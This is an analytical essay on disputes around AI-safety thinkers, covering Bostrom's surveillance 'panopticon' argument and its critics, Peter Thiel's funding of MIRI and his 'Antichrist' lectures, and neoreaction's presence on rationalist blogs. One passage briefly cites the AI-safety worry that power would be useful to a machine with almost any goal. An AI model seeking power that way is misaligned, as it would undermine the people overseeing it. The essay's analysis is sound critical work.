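Another possibility is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one willing attacker or thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, the risk rises with the logarithm of the number of willing people. For example, cutting the group from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers the base-10 logarithm from about 3.9 to about 3.6, which reduces the risk by around 8 per cent.

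That leaves policing and global governance. If the police could stop anybody who began preparing an act of mass destruction, they could contain many Type 1 dangers. They would do little about Type 2a, where states are the threat. Stronger control at home might make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Bostrom wants a global authority for these cases that can forbid every state to use the technology destructively. It could also handle Type 2b by making each country do its share.

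Some dangers would require both surveillance and world government. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He concludes that the two measures together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type 0 vulnerabilities, which involve accidents, are an exception because the people who cause them believe they are acting safely.

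### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates how intensive the policing could be with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", which hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI identifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If anything looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or dispatch an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

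Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price by reducing ordinary crime.

Bostrom also discusses locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but he does not say that the public would be right.

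A blogger could post a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, but a surveillance system takes years to build, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and warns that it carries a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". As a safeguard, he suggests a design that would work only with the permission of several independent bodies, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

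### The conditions he attaches

Bostrom calls his argument a "pro tanto reason" for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. He says its strength is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true". He writes that "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments", and repeats the point in his conclusion. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He adds that it could be "game over for political progress" if a pernicious ideology captured a world government.

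The policing he supports also has the narrow aim of suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. His argument supports wider powers only where they help with that.

Other passages are harder to defend. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He adds that the power needed to stabilise the world need not work by "only fully legitimate means". Even if a surveillance project made totalitarianism more likely overall, he says, it "might be worth accepting that risk".

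### The dispute over what he claimed

In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote that Bostrom's paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems", which an authoritarian state might then take over. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this misleading because it left out Bostrom's hedges, and thought it would have been fairer to acknowledge them and then say that he takes too little account of the dangers of his own solutions.

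A critic replied that Bostrom's intentions matter less than what his readers take away. Bostrom had published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of "policy implications" at the top. He had ended a popular version in the magazine Aeon by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. The critic also said that "turnkey totalitarianism" was the centrepiece of Bostrom's TED talk and his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris.

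The critic is right about the policy box but exaggerates what Bostrom said in his TED talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*. Bostrom never used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" in the talk, and he stressed "huge downsides" and "massive risks" in both mass surveillance and global governance. He did, however, present them as the two general methods of protection, said "we probably would need both", and joked that the name "freedom tag" would make the device "go down better". The phrase did come up with Harris, whose episode notes for *Will We Destroy the Future?* (Harris, 2019) list "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" as one of ten topics, along with the simulation argument and extraterrestrial life.

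The condition in Bostrom's argument was easy to omit when retelling it. Futurism, for example, reported from the TED conference that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance "will be necessary" to keep humanity from being destroyed by its own technology, though it also quoted one of his caveats.

Cremer and Kemp accurately summarise what Bostrom thinks some black balls would require, but their summary is wrong if it means that he recommends building the surveillance system now. In the policy box, Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction. He adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention does.

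Another commenter on the forum made a better criticism than either of these readings. The commenter thought Bostrom was trying to write both a philosophical exercise, which can speculate boldly, and a guide to policy, which must take great care over how people might misuse it. The commenter also thought a handful of sentences on the drawbacks was far too little for a policy article about watching the whole world. Bostrom's explanation is that the drawbacks are "already rather well known and widely appreciated". That would be enough for a seminar, but a policy article should at least say something about the states that have actually tried mass surveillance.

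### Objections to the argument

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that many people want a global catastrophe. Terrorists usually want something else, so governments can sometimes bargain with them, and the cults that want destruction for its own sake are small and probably less competent. Brewer also points out that causing terrible harm already looks fairly easy, and some people would like to do it, yet it keeps not happening. Bostrom would answer that a single group is enough if the weapon is powerful enough, and that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. Brewer gives good reason to doubt that the world is close to a Type 1 vulnerability. This does not affect Bostrom's claims about what would follow from one, because a weapon that nobody would use is not a Type 1 vulnerability.

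A longer essay on the Effective Altruism Forum grants that black balls may exist but argues that a global surveillance state would make the danger worse. Many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving people inside their own borders. A world state could protect humanity only while it stayed in power, so it would crush dissent and hold back any technology that threatened its position. It would also develop the technologies it was supposed to contain, such as nuclear weapons to use against rebels and AI to watch everybody. This reasoning comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal.

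The same author adds that a government able to prevent a catastrophe might not do so. For example, existing governments subsidise fossil fuels and inefficient farming, although economists have long explained the harm.

One reader replied that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for a limited period and for particular activities. The critic answered that this requires a reliable way to take the powers back afterwards. The critic has the better argument on this point, because Bostrom suggests safeguards against abuse but no way of ending the system, and he quotes a warning that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle".

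Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which stricter policing turns into creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to make even stricter policing necessary. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel cannot show how common such people are, and Ćirković asks for more research. But if the effect is real, it weakens Bostrom's proposal in the case it suits best. Ćirković also defends Bostrom against critics who miss that the extreme measures apply only in proportion to the threat.

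### Milder measures

Ćirković proposes two alternatives. One is to deradicalise potential attackers, which Bostrom estimates would help only a little. The other is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that for some dangerous technologies, merely learning that they are possible seems almost enough to bring them about. This counts against the map, because a good map of black balls would also be a list of things for an attacker to try.

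Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution, worth considering only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close. He suspects there are other solutions but does not choose one. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while giving very strong guarantees of existing liberties. He is encouraged that most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight, because this means many obvious improvements remain untried.

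The experience of democracies is less encouraging. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Feldstein, who found that governments of all kinds, from closed autocracies to advanced democracies, were using AI surveillance in every major region of the world. He concluded that even democracies with robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

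The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for the opposite approach, speeding technology up. Vaccines or better masks could protect people from an engineered virus without anyone watching them. The author imagines an urn that holds one black ball and one white ball, its antidote. Drawing one ball at a time gives an even chance of getting the black ball first, but drawing both together always includes the antidote. A reader objected that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to succeed only once in one place, whereas a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. This objection seems decisive against speeding up technology in general, but it leaves a good case for developing antidotes early.

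Bostrom recommends starting with milder measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of materials, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. He considers these measures prudent but thinks they would address only some of the dangers. His critics disagree with him mainly about what to do if such measures prove insufficient.

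### Permanent tyranny as an existential risk

Brewer notes that Bostrom counts totalitarian "lock-in", a tyranny that nobody can ever end, among the existential risks. Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord uses a similar definition, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* says that a stable regime of AI surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. The panopticon could therefore cause one of the disasters the movement exists to prevent.

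Bostrom does not fully address the difficulty this creates. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, and the world might recover from that, whereas it could not, by definition, recover from permanent tyranny. Anyone who thinks, as many longtermists do, that permanent losses matter far more than temporary ones should therefore be especially reluctant to risk permanent tyranny to prevent a catastrophe the world could recover from. The case for taking that risk is stronger if the black ball would kill everyone.

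Bostrom's one argument on the other side is that if governments are likely to build surveillance states in a panic after a disaster, a system designed carefully in calmer times might make totalitarianism less likely by taking the place of a worse one. This is possible, but it depends on governments still running the system carefully once the panic arrives.

### Whether the paper changed what the movement proposed

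The paper reached influential people in AI safety. Bostrom thanks more than thirty people for comments and discussion, including Ord and Paul Christiano, though this does not show that they agreed with him. In 2022, several posts on the Effective Altruism Forum argued against universal surveillance. In response, a member of Bostrom's staff wrote there of having long wished for more discussion of the paper, which suggests that it was not steering the movement.

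The field also did not begin asking for stronger controls soon after Bostrom's paper came out. Two years later, Cremer and Kemp complained that scholars of existential risk rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies and preferred to adjust the order in which they arrived. This preference helps explain how Bostrom arrived at surveillance, since if people will eventually invent nearly everything, somebody has to watch what they do with it.

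The treaty MIRI later proposed would ban research on stronger AI, partly so that inspectors never have to search ordinary people's computers. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that this kind of prohibition had limited promise and that this kind of surveillance might be necessary.

The treaty is closer to Bostrom's views on global governance. The United States and China would enforce it even against countries that had not joined, much as his dominant superpower might impose a scheme on everyone else. Its chip tracking also resembles a suggestion in his TED talk to confine DNA synthesis to four or five places in the world, so that governments would have "choke points" in an emergency. But governments controlled uranium long before he wrote, and MIRI's team could have found both ideas in the history of nuclear weapons. None of the critics in this dispute names an AI safety organisation that has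 asked for everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

### The four claims

Bostrom argued in print that universal surveillance and strong global governance might be necessary. Under his hypothesis, the governance could come from powerful multilateral institutions or from the dominance of one superpower. This gives the belief claim some support, especially in the sense of deciding for others without their consent. It does not show that he rejects democracy or wants the panopticon built, and quoting him without his conditions misstates his position.

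There is little evidence that Bostrom's argument influenced the movement. His ideas could easily have reached it, but the best-known proposal for stopping AI, a treaty, avoids universal surveillance, and its resemblance to his global governance is more simply explained by arms control. His panopticon is therefore also weak evidence about whether current proposals are authoritarian. The treaty's inspections and airstrikes are coercive enough to need their own justification.

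The claim about credibility is the weakest. A frightening remedy is not evidence that the danger is imaginary, and the movement's warnings about AI do not depend on Bostrom's urn argument, since he had published *Superintelligence* five years earlier.

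## Peter Thiel as early funder and later accuser

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was a major funder of Yudkowsky's institute for about ten years, and some critics of the movement treat his money as a sign of its politics. In September 2025 he told a closed audience in San Francisco that people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom were "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He now argues that people who warn of catastrophe are preparing the way for a world tyranny.

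### What Thiel gave

Thiel's support began at the end of 2005. Over the next two months he matched donations up to $100,000, and the institute raised the full amount, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006. *SIAI* (2011), an outside review that drew on the institute's tax returns, found that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007. Two other donors gave a combined $198,000, and the three gifts made up most of the institute's donations that year.

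The best evidence of Thiel's share of the institute's budget comes from February 2011, when Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff. They estimated that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36 to 50 per cent of the total. The four full-time employees together earned about $226,000, including Yudkowsky's $80,000, so Thiel's gift would have covered all their salaries.

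His foundation gave MIRI another $250,000 in 2014, according to its tax filing for that year, *Return of Private Foundation* (2015). According to Timelines, the support continued until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the foundation's total as $1,627,000. The gifts with known dates add up to $725,000, so more than half the money seems to have come in other years. Open Philanthropy has since given MIRI almost ten times as much as Thiel did.

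Thiel also helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on smarter-than-human AI and other emerging technologies. The institute launched it with him and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford in 2006 and ran it until 2012. The 2007 conference cost about $102,000 and charged no admission, but by 2010 the Summit was making money. Thiel spoke at the first effective altruism summit in 2013. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* says he also funded Leverage Research, another group near the rationalists, for many years. Its author believes Thiel has not been active in these circles for about a decade.

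### What the money could have changed

Thiel's main contribution to the institute was probably helping it survive. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the tax review, concluded that the institute could not have provided its services without his initial support. His name was also useful. When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two biggest supporters.

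There is much less evidence that Thiel set the research agenda. Yudkowsky had already turned to alignment, and in 2005 he was writing chapters for Bostrom's book on global catastrophes. In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, its director of research, and the next year it helped to fund OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. These decisions look like the influence of a patron who wanted faster progress, but the institute had intended to build a safe AI itself since 2000, and nothing in these records connects Goertzel's appointment to Thiel. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Thiel was still supplying at least a third of the institute's income around that time, so his funding does not seem to have depended on the project.

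The 2014 tax filing also suggests that Thiel supervised lightly, since it lists him as spending two hours a week as chairman of the whole foundation. MIRI received a "general grant" of about 3 per cent of the nearly $8 million the foundation paid out. Other recipients included anti-ageing researchers, a group that promotes floating cities, the Ayn Rand Institute and the Human Rights Foundation. Several of these are libertarian causes, so MIRI fits a pattern in Thiel's giving, but this doesn't show that he told MIRI what to think. The foundation also gave $29,167 to a young programmer, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times as much as Thiel.

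The evidence on hiring is indirect. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, months before Thiel's first gift. A commenter on the tax review suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support had it stayed in Atlanta, and argued that Silicon Valley was the best place to find both donors and staff. If so, the need for support from rich technologists in general may have affected whom the institute recruited. Libertarian assumptions could have entered the movement this way, but the effect would have been much the same with a different investor.

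The Summit may have affected the movement's tone by placing its warnings among futurists and technology enthusiasts. Timelines quotes a claim that the conference also played "a key causal role" in interesting the physicist Max Tegmark in the subject and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute. The institute later published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, an outcome Thiel can hardly have wanted.

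Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* holds Thiel partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. That is fair given the budget figures, but they are not enough to show that Yudkowsky shared the politics of Thiel, who also backed Curtis Yarvin, a blogger opposed to democracy. In 2011 the institute's staff presented Thiel as proof that serious people believed in their work. By 2023 some LessWrong commenters were citing his donations to Donald Trump's cause as a reason to ignore what he said about them.

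### Thiel's account of the change

Thiel believes that the institute abandoned the purpose he had paid for. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of his remarks at the Oxford Union that January. He remembered the institute as "accelerationist" and utopian, with members who thought AI was somewhat dangerous but wanted progress to go faster. By 2015, he said, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had gone from transhumanist to Luddite, and he thought Yudkowsky confirmed this in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity would not solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

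Thiel is right that the institute's aim changed. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that their mission was to make sure somebody built a friendly AI before an unfriendly one, and that they hoped eventually to assemble their own team to build it. MIRI now wants everyone to stop developing advanced AI. But Thiel is wrong if he means that the fear of AI came later, because Yudkowsky was already warning about it when Thiel made his first gift.

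They may never have agreed about how close the danger was. In a talk transcribed in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, Thiel called himself "super pro-technology in all its forms" and compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on Earth. The person who posted the transcript took him to mean that general AI was a real but very distant issue. Someone with that view could willingly fund research on making AI safe and still object when the researchers asked the world to stop building it.

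### Why fear could lead to a world state

Thiel set out his argument at length in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He starts with the Antichrist, a deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, and allows that it could be a person, a type of person or a political system. In two early twentieth-century works of fiction, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither writer gives a convincing reason why people submit to him. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied that reason, because after 1945 people could believe that humanity might destroy itself. In his account, an Antichrist would come to power by talking about Armageddon all the time.

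Thiel says the Antichrist would offer protection, under the slogan "peace and safety," a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He sees nothing wrong with peace or safety, but says people will give up far more for them when they think the alternative is the destruction of everything.

Thiel then argues that only a world state could provide this protection, because a dangerous technology has to be stopped everywhere. He reads Bostrom as recommending effective world government with "extremely effective policing". To stop people from programming a dangerous AI, he says, such a government would in some sense have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

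Thiel expects a world government to be a tyranny because nobody could leave it and no outside power could check it. He cites Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of absolute power, and compares the result to East Germany with no way out. It might also fail to stop AI from going wrong.

Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous but believes a society without growth would be more dangerous, because people would fight over a fixed stock of wealth and turn to autocrats. He wants to avoid both catastrophe and a world state, but if he had to choose which to worry about, he would choose the world state, "because no one's worried about it".

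### The lectures of autumn 2025

Thiel repeated the argument in four off-the-record lectures for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian group for people in technology. Recordings leaked. In the first lecture, on 15 September, he said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, but today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, and Yudkowsky.

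Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second lecture Thiel used the word "legionnaires" for people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg who, he said, "argue for world government to stop science". A legionnaire serves the Antichrist without necessarily being him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel considers such people naive rather than consciously evil. He thinks they want treaties and common rules, and that a future tyrant would take over whatever they had built.

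This description of Yudkowsky and Bostrom is inaccurate, because neither wants to stop all science. Yudkowsky's proposed ban concerns AI, and Bostrom opposed a general halt to technology.

Yudkowsky answered on religious grounds. In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, he said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views "compatible with conventional Christian belief". This is a good reply to someone who claims to speak from Christian tradition, but it does not address the political argument, which does not depend on belief in the Antichrist.

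Thiel's use of scripture is also open to question. An effective altruist who wrote a careful account of his views pointed out that readers usually take the verse about "peace and safety" to mean that most people will feel secure just before disaster strikes. On that reading, the people offering false comfort could be those who say there is little to fear from AI. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife objected to Thiel's use of another passage, in which Paul mentions a force that restrains the Antichrist. Paul never explains what the force is, so the passage gives little support to any particular politics.

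### The dispute with the Vatican in 2026

In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome, a few hundred metres from the Vatican. Father Paolo Benanti, who once advised Pope Francis on AI, rejected the plan and likened it to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. Thiel also published two essays with Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine First Things. In the second, they portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who cites existential risks to justify sweeping powers.

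By July, Lichtenberg was citing reports that Thiel had extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, claiming that the Pope's openness to regulating AI made him an unwitting helper too. In the 2025 lectures, Thiel had already worried about a union of church and state and said that Vice President J.D. Vance was too close to the Pope.

If the reports are right, Thiel's accusations are weaker evidence about the founders' politics. Leo's views on government did not come from the Extropian mailing list or from Yudkowsky. Thiel's charge applies to anyone who wants international rules for AI, whatever their background.

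### The argument without the Antichrist

The same effective altruist, who neither endorsed nor criticised Thiel's views, offered a secular version of them. Would-be tyrants often say they need special powers to protect society from a great threat. One way to recognise them is to look for people who demand sacrifices to counter a threat that isn't very large. On this account, AI safety fits the description because AI will not transform the world all that much and holding it back would cause stagnation, so people should accept somewhat more risk from new technology in return for growth.

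Reason's writer also found a familiar libertarian argument under the theology and compared it to *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the historian Robert Higgs about how governments expand in emergencies. In the third lecture, Thiel named tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as existing parts of an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. These are real examples of states cooperating to watch people, but governments built them to target tax evaders, terrorists and hostile regimes, not in response to warnings about AI.

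The secular version depends heavily on the belief that the risk from AI is modest. Thiel has said that AI is probably about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. If he is right, a worldwide ban would be an enormous overreaction. But if superintelligence could kill everybody, the test no longer picks out people like Yudkowsky, because they would be asking for drastic action against a threat that really is large. Nobody can therefore use the test to decide whether to believe them without first looking at the evidence about AI.

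Regulation also doesn't obviously lead to a world state. During the Hoover interview, the host played a 1946 film with the message "one world or none", and no world government has followed. Thiel complains that other countries defer to American regulators on drugs and nuclear reactors, but those rules spread without a world state to impose them. His remark about keystrokes fits Bostrom's panopticon much better than MIRI's treaty, which aims to leave ordinary computers alone. His point about the lack of an exit is stronger, because a country couldn't escape that treaty by refusing to sign.

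Thiel's fear of stagnation comes partly from René Girard, who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there. Girard thought that people copy one another's desires and so fight over the same things. Growth eases the conflict by giving them more to share. Thiel thinks halting AI would do so much harm because hardly anything else is advancing quickly. But he has also said that he isn't sure AI is enough to end the stagnation. If AI would do little for growth, the world would lose less by stopping it. A society that stopped AI could also restart it later, unless stagnation had by then produced the permanent tyranny that Thiel fears.

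Some people do worry about such a tyranny. Bostrom, for example, counts it among the existential risks. Neglect would be a good reason to study the danger more, but it wouldn't make a world state more likely than a disaster caused by AI.

### The Palantir objection

Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance software to governments. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* argues that his description of the Antichrist, as someone who talks about the apocalypse and is interested in control and surveillance, fits Thiel himself. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat similarly suggested to him that the Antichrist might use Palantir's technology. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments, but grants that the theology may be sincere.

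Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but dismissing the argument on that ground would be the genetic fallacy again, this time in the movement's favor. The more damaging problem is that his argument also applies to Palantir. Thiel condemns people who want treaties, even if they mean well, because a tyrant could later misuse what they build. A tyrant could misuse Palantir's surveillance software in the same way, whatever its founders intended. Thiel could reply that software sold to separate countries is less dangerous than a single world authority, because rival states still check each other. But he also says that the United States is a natural candidate both to resist the one-world state and to become it, and Palantir works with the American government.

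In the lectures Thiel also spoke approvingly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a rogue force. He warns about this same process, in which people excuse a government for escaping its usual limits because they fear something terrible.

### An early patron who became an opponent

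Thiel's politics do not easily explain the movement's later course. He supplied up to half of the institute's income in one year, yet its leaders went on to ask for the kind of international control he most opposes. His money may have helped keep the institute running without giving him much influence over how its ideas developed.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that MIRI avoided asking for regulation because it depended on a libertarian donor. Thiel's support ended around 2015, but MIRI kept relying on technical research for years afterwards, and Yudkowsky did not publish his call for a worldwide ban until 2023. If the money had been holding him back, he would probably have spoken up sooner. MIRI may still have chosen its words with donors in mind, as charities do, but neither the tax records nor the staff's conversation with Karnofsky shows it changing a position to keep Thiel's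 support.

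## Neoreaction and the rationalist blogs

Peter Thiel also backed Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who founded neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement. Writing as Mencius Moldbug, Yarvin argued on his blog that an all-powerful chief executive should replace America's elected government. He commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson wrote, before he was widely known. Some critics conclude that the rationalists absorbed his contempt for democracy, others that they gave his followers a place to recruit. Rationalists reply that few of them were ever neoreactionaries, and that arguing with neoreactionaries did not mean agreeing with them.

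### Yarvin's case against democracy

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander Siskind, who blogs as Scott Alexander, defined neoreaction in Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) as support for older ideas of government and society, especially traditional monarchy and an ethno-nationalist state. Its followers disagreed about the kind of monarchy. Some preferred a feudal aristocracy and others an absolute king, while Yarvin usually wanted a state that worked like a company.

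In *Moldbug Sold Out*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reprints long passages of Yarvin's early writing. Yarvin thinks political parties exist for "seizing and wielding power". In his account, a party that wins has to reward its supporters, and a party with scruples loses to one without them. If a single party gets complete control, it can divert all the state's revenue to its supporters. He therefore claims that "totalitarianism is democracy in its full-blown, most malignant form".

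His remedy, neocameralism, would end the contest for power. Shareholders would own the country and collect its revenue as dividends. Their directors would appoint a chief executive to rule without facing elections, and could dismiss one who did badly. Every government weapon, down to small arms, would need a code to fire, so rebelling troops could not use their guns. Many such companies would govern small neighbouring states, and people could move out of a badly run one.

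Yarvin also thought that voters govern less than they suppose, because universities and the press, which he called "the Cathedral", form their opinions. In a later interview with The New York Times, which a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he called democracy "very weak" because mass immigration continues although strong majorities oppose it. His complaint there is that voters get too little of what they want, which does not clearly support ending elections.

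In *Reactionary Bricolage*, the sociologist James Rosenberg (2026) argues that Yarvin is novel because he combines anti-democratic theory with "a computational understanding of society". Yarvin treats government as a system with a design fault, which helps to explain why programmers read him.

### From Overcoming Bias to More Right

Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias under the name Mencius in 2007 and 2008, before LessWrong split off from the blog. Hanson linked to Yarvin's writing and debated him live. One LessWrong member had the impression that Hanson found many of Yarvin's ideas interesting at first and thought less of him later.

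A few LessWrong members became neoreactionaries and started a group blog called More Right, a pun on LessWrong's name. One of them was Michael Anissimov, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute. In the announcement, *More Right launched*, the bloggers said they had begun with the science of how human reasoning fails and ended up reading "serious 19th century gentlemen denouncing democracy". Some LessWrong members welcomed the new blog because they hoped it would draw discussions of race and seduction techniques away from their own site. A reader in Russia objected when one of the bloggers mentioned Vladimir Putin as an efficient authoritarian, and described a bureaucracy paralysed by nepotism and corruption.

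Anissimov is the most direct link between neoreaction and AI safety, since he had worked for the first AI safety organisation. But the critics who mention him do not identify any research or policy there that reflected his politics.

The technology press picked up the association in November 2013, when Finley (2013) wrote in TechCrunch's *Geeks for Monarchy* that readers might have seen neoreactionaries on LessWrong "having cryptic conversations" about Moldbug (Curtis Yarvin), though he added that they weren't exactly rampant. Yudkowsky objected in a note on an old LessWrong post that had asked why Moldbug was so popular there. He replied that Moldbug wasn't popular, since only 30 of 1,195 people in the site's 2012 survey had identified with Moldbug or with reaction. Yudkowsky thought Yarvin's time on Overcoming Bias, when he brought along some of his own readers, was enough to explain even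 those 30.

Another member showed how even a small minority could make the site look neoreactionary. If the world had 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, and 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read LessWrong, 99 per cent of its readers would be liberals. But half of all neoreactionaries would read it, so they would naturally think of it as one of their sites. Somebody pointed out in reply that this doesn't explain why liberals made the same association.

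### The charge that the blogs were a recruiting ground

Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* discusses Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Nick Land, the movement's other leading theorist. Its title refers to Roko's Basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a vengeful future AI. In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Eruditorum Press), which she wrote in May 2016 while raising money for the book, Sandifer says that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary" and that he explicitly rejects the philosophy. She calls him a crackpot, but also "one of the good guys". People who cite the book as proof that he belongs to the far right have misread her.

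She criticizes the rationalists for their associations. She cites Anissimov, the comments on Overcoming Bias, the money from Thiel, and a character in one of Land's novellas, "Alex Scott", who voices one of Alexander's theories. She also reports that, according to many former members, a significant part of LessWrong was once vocally neoreactionary and a larger part was willing to take such ideas seriously. The survey figures and these accounts can both be right, because a few people who post every day can dominate a discussion.

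Sandifer is much harsher about Alexander. In a passage quoted in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (Korman 2024), she says that a group of rationalists fell for pseudoscience about race and genetics, and that Alexander's blog became "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment". Jonathan Korman, who writes the blog Miniver, agrees and gives examples. In 2014 a regular commenter on Alexander's blog described his worldview as "ultra-authoritarian fascism". Alexander told him it was creepy, but later that year passed on an appeal for money for him, praising him as a commenter "of rare honesty and insight".

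Some rationalists noticed the attraction themselves. In a LessWrong thread with 621 comments, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, one member called the idea of a "patriarchal racially-stratified monarchy" catnip for the site because most communities would never debate it, it came with history to study, and people had not already heard the arguments on television. The member was worried enough to promise to post about it at most once a month.

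The person who started the thread had discovered neoreaction through LessWrong, so the site did publicise it, but publicity is only the first step towards recruitment. Two people who described how they came to these ideas started elsewhere, one with a dislike of Democrats in Massachusetts and the other with an interest in the sacred that began years before reading Yarvin. Sandifer and Korman make a good case that the blogs exposed readers to far-right ideas, but neither counts converts, so how many of those readers joined anything remains a guess.

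### Alexander's 2014 email

After The New York Times published an article about Slate Star Codex, Alexander accused its reporter, Cade Metz, of dishonesty. Topher Brennan, an internet acquaintance, thought this hypocritical, and in 2021 he posted an email in which Alexander had tried to persuade him that neoreactionaries were worth reading. Korman quotes the email at length, with some hesitation about sharing a private message.

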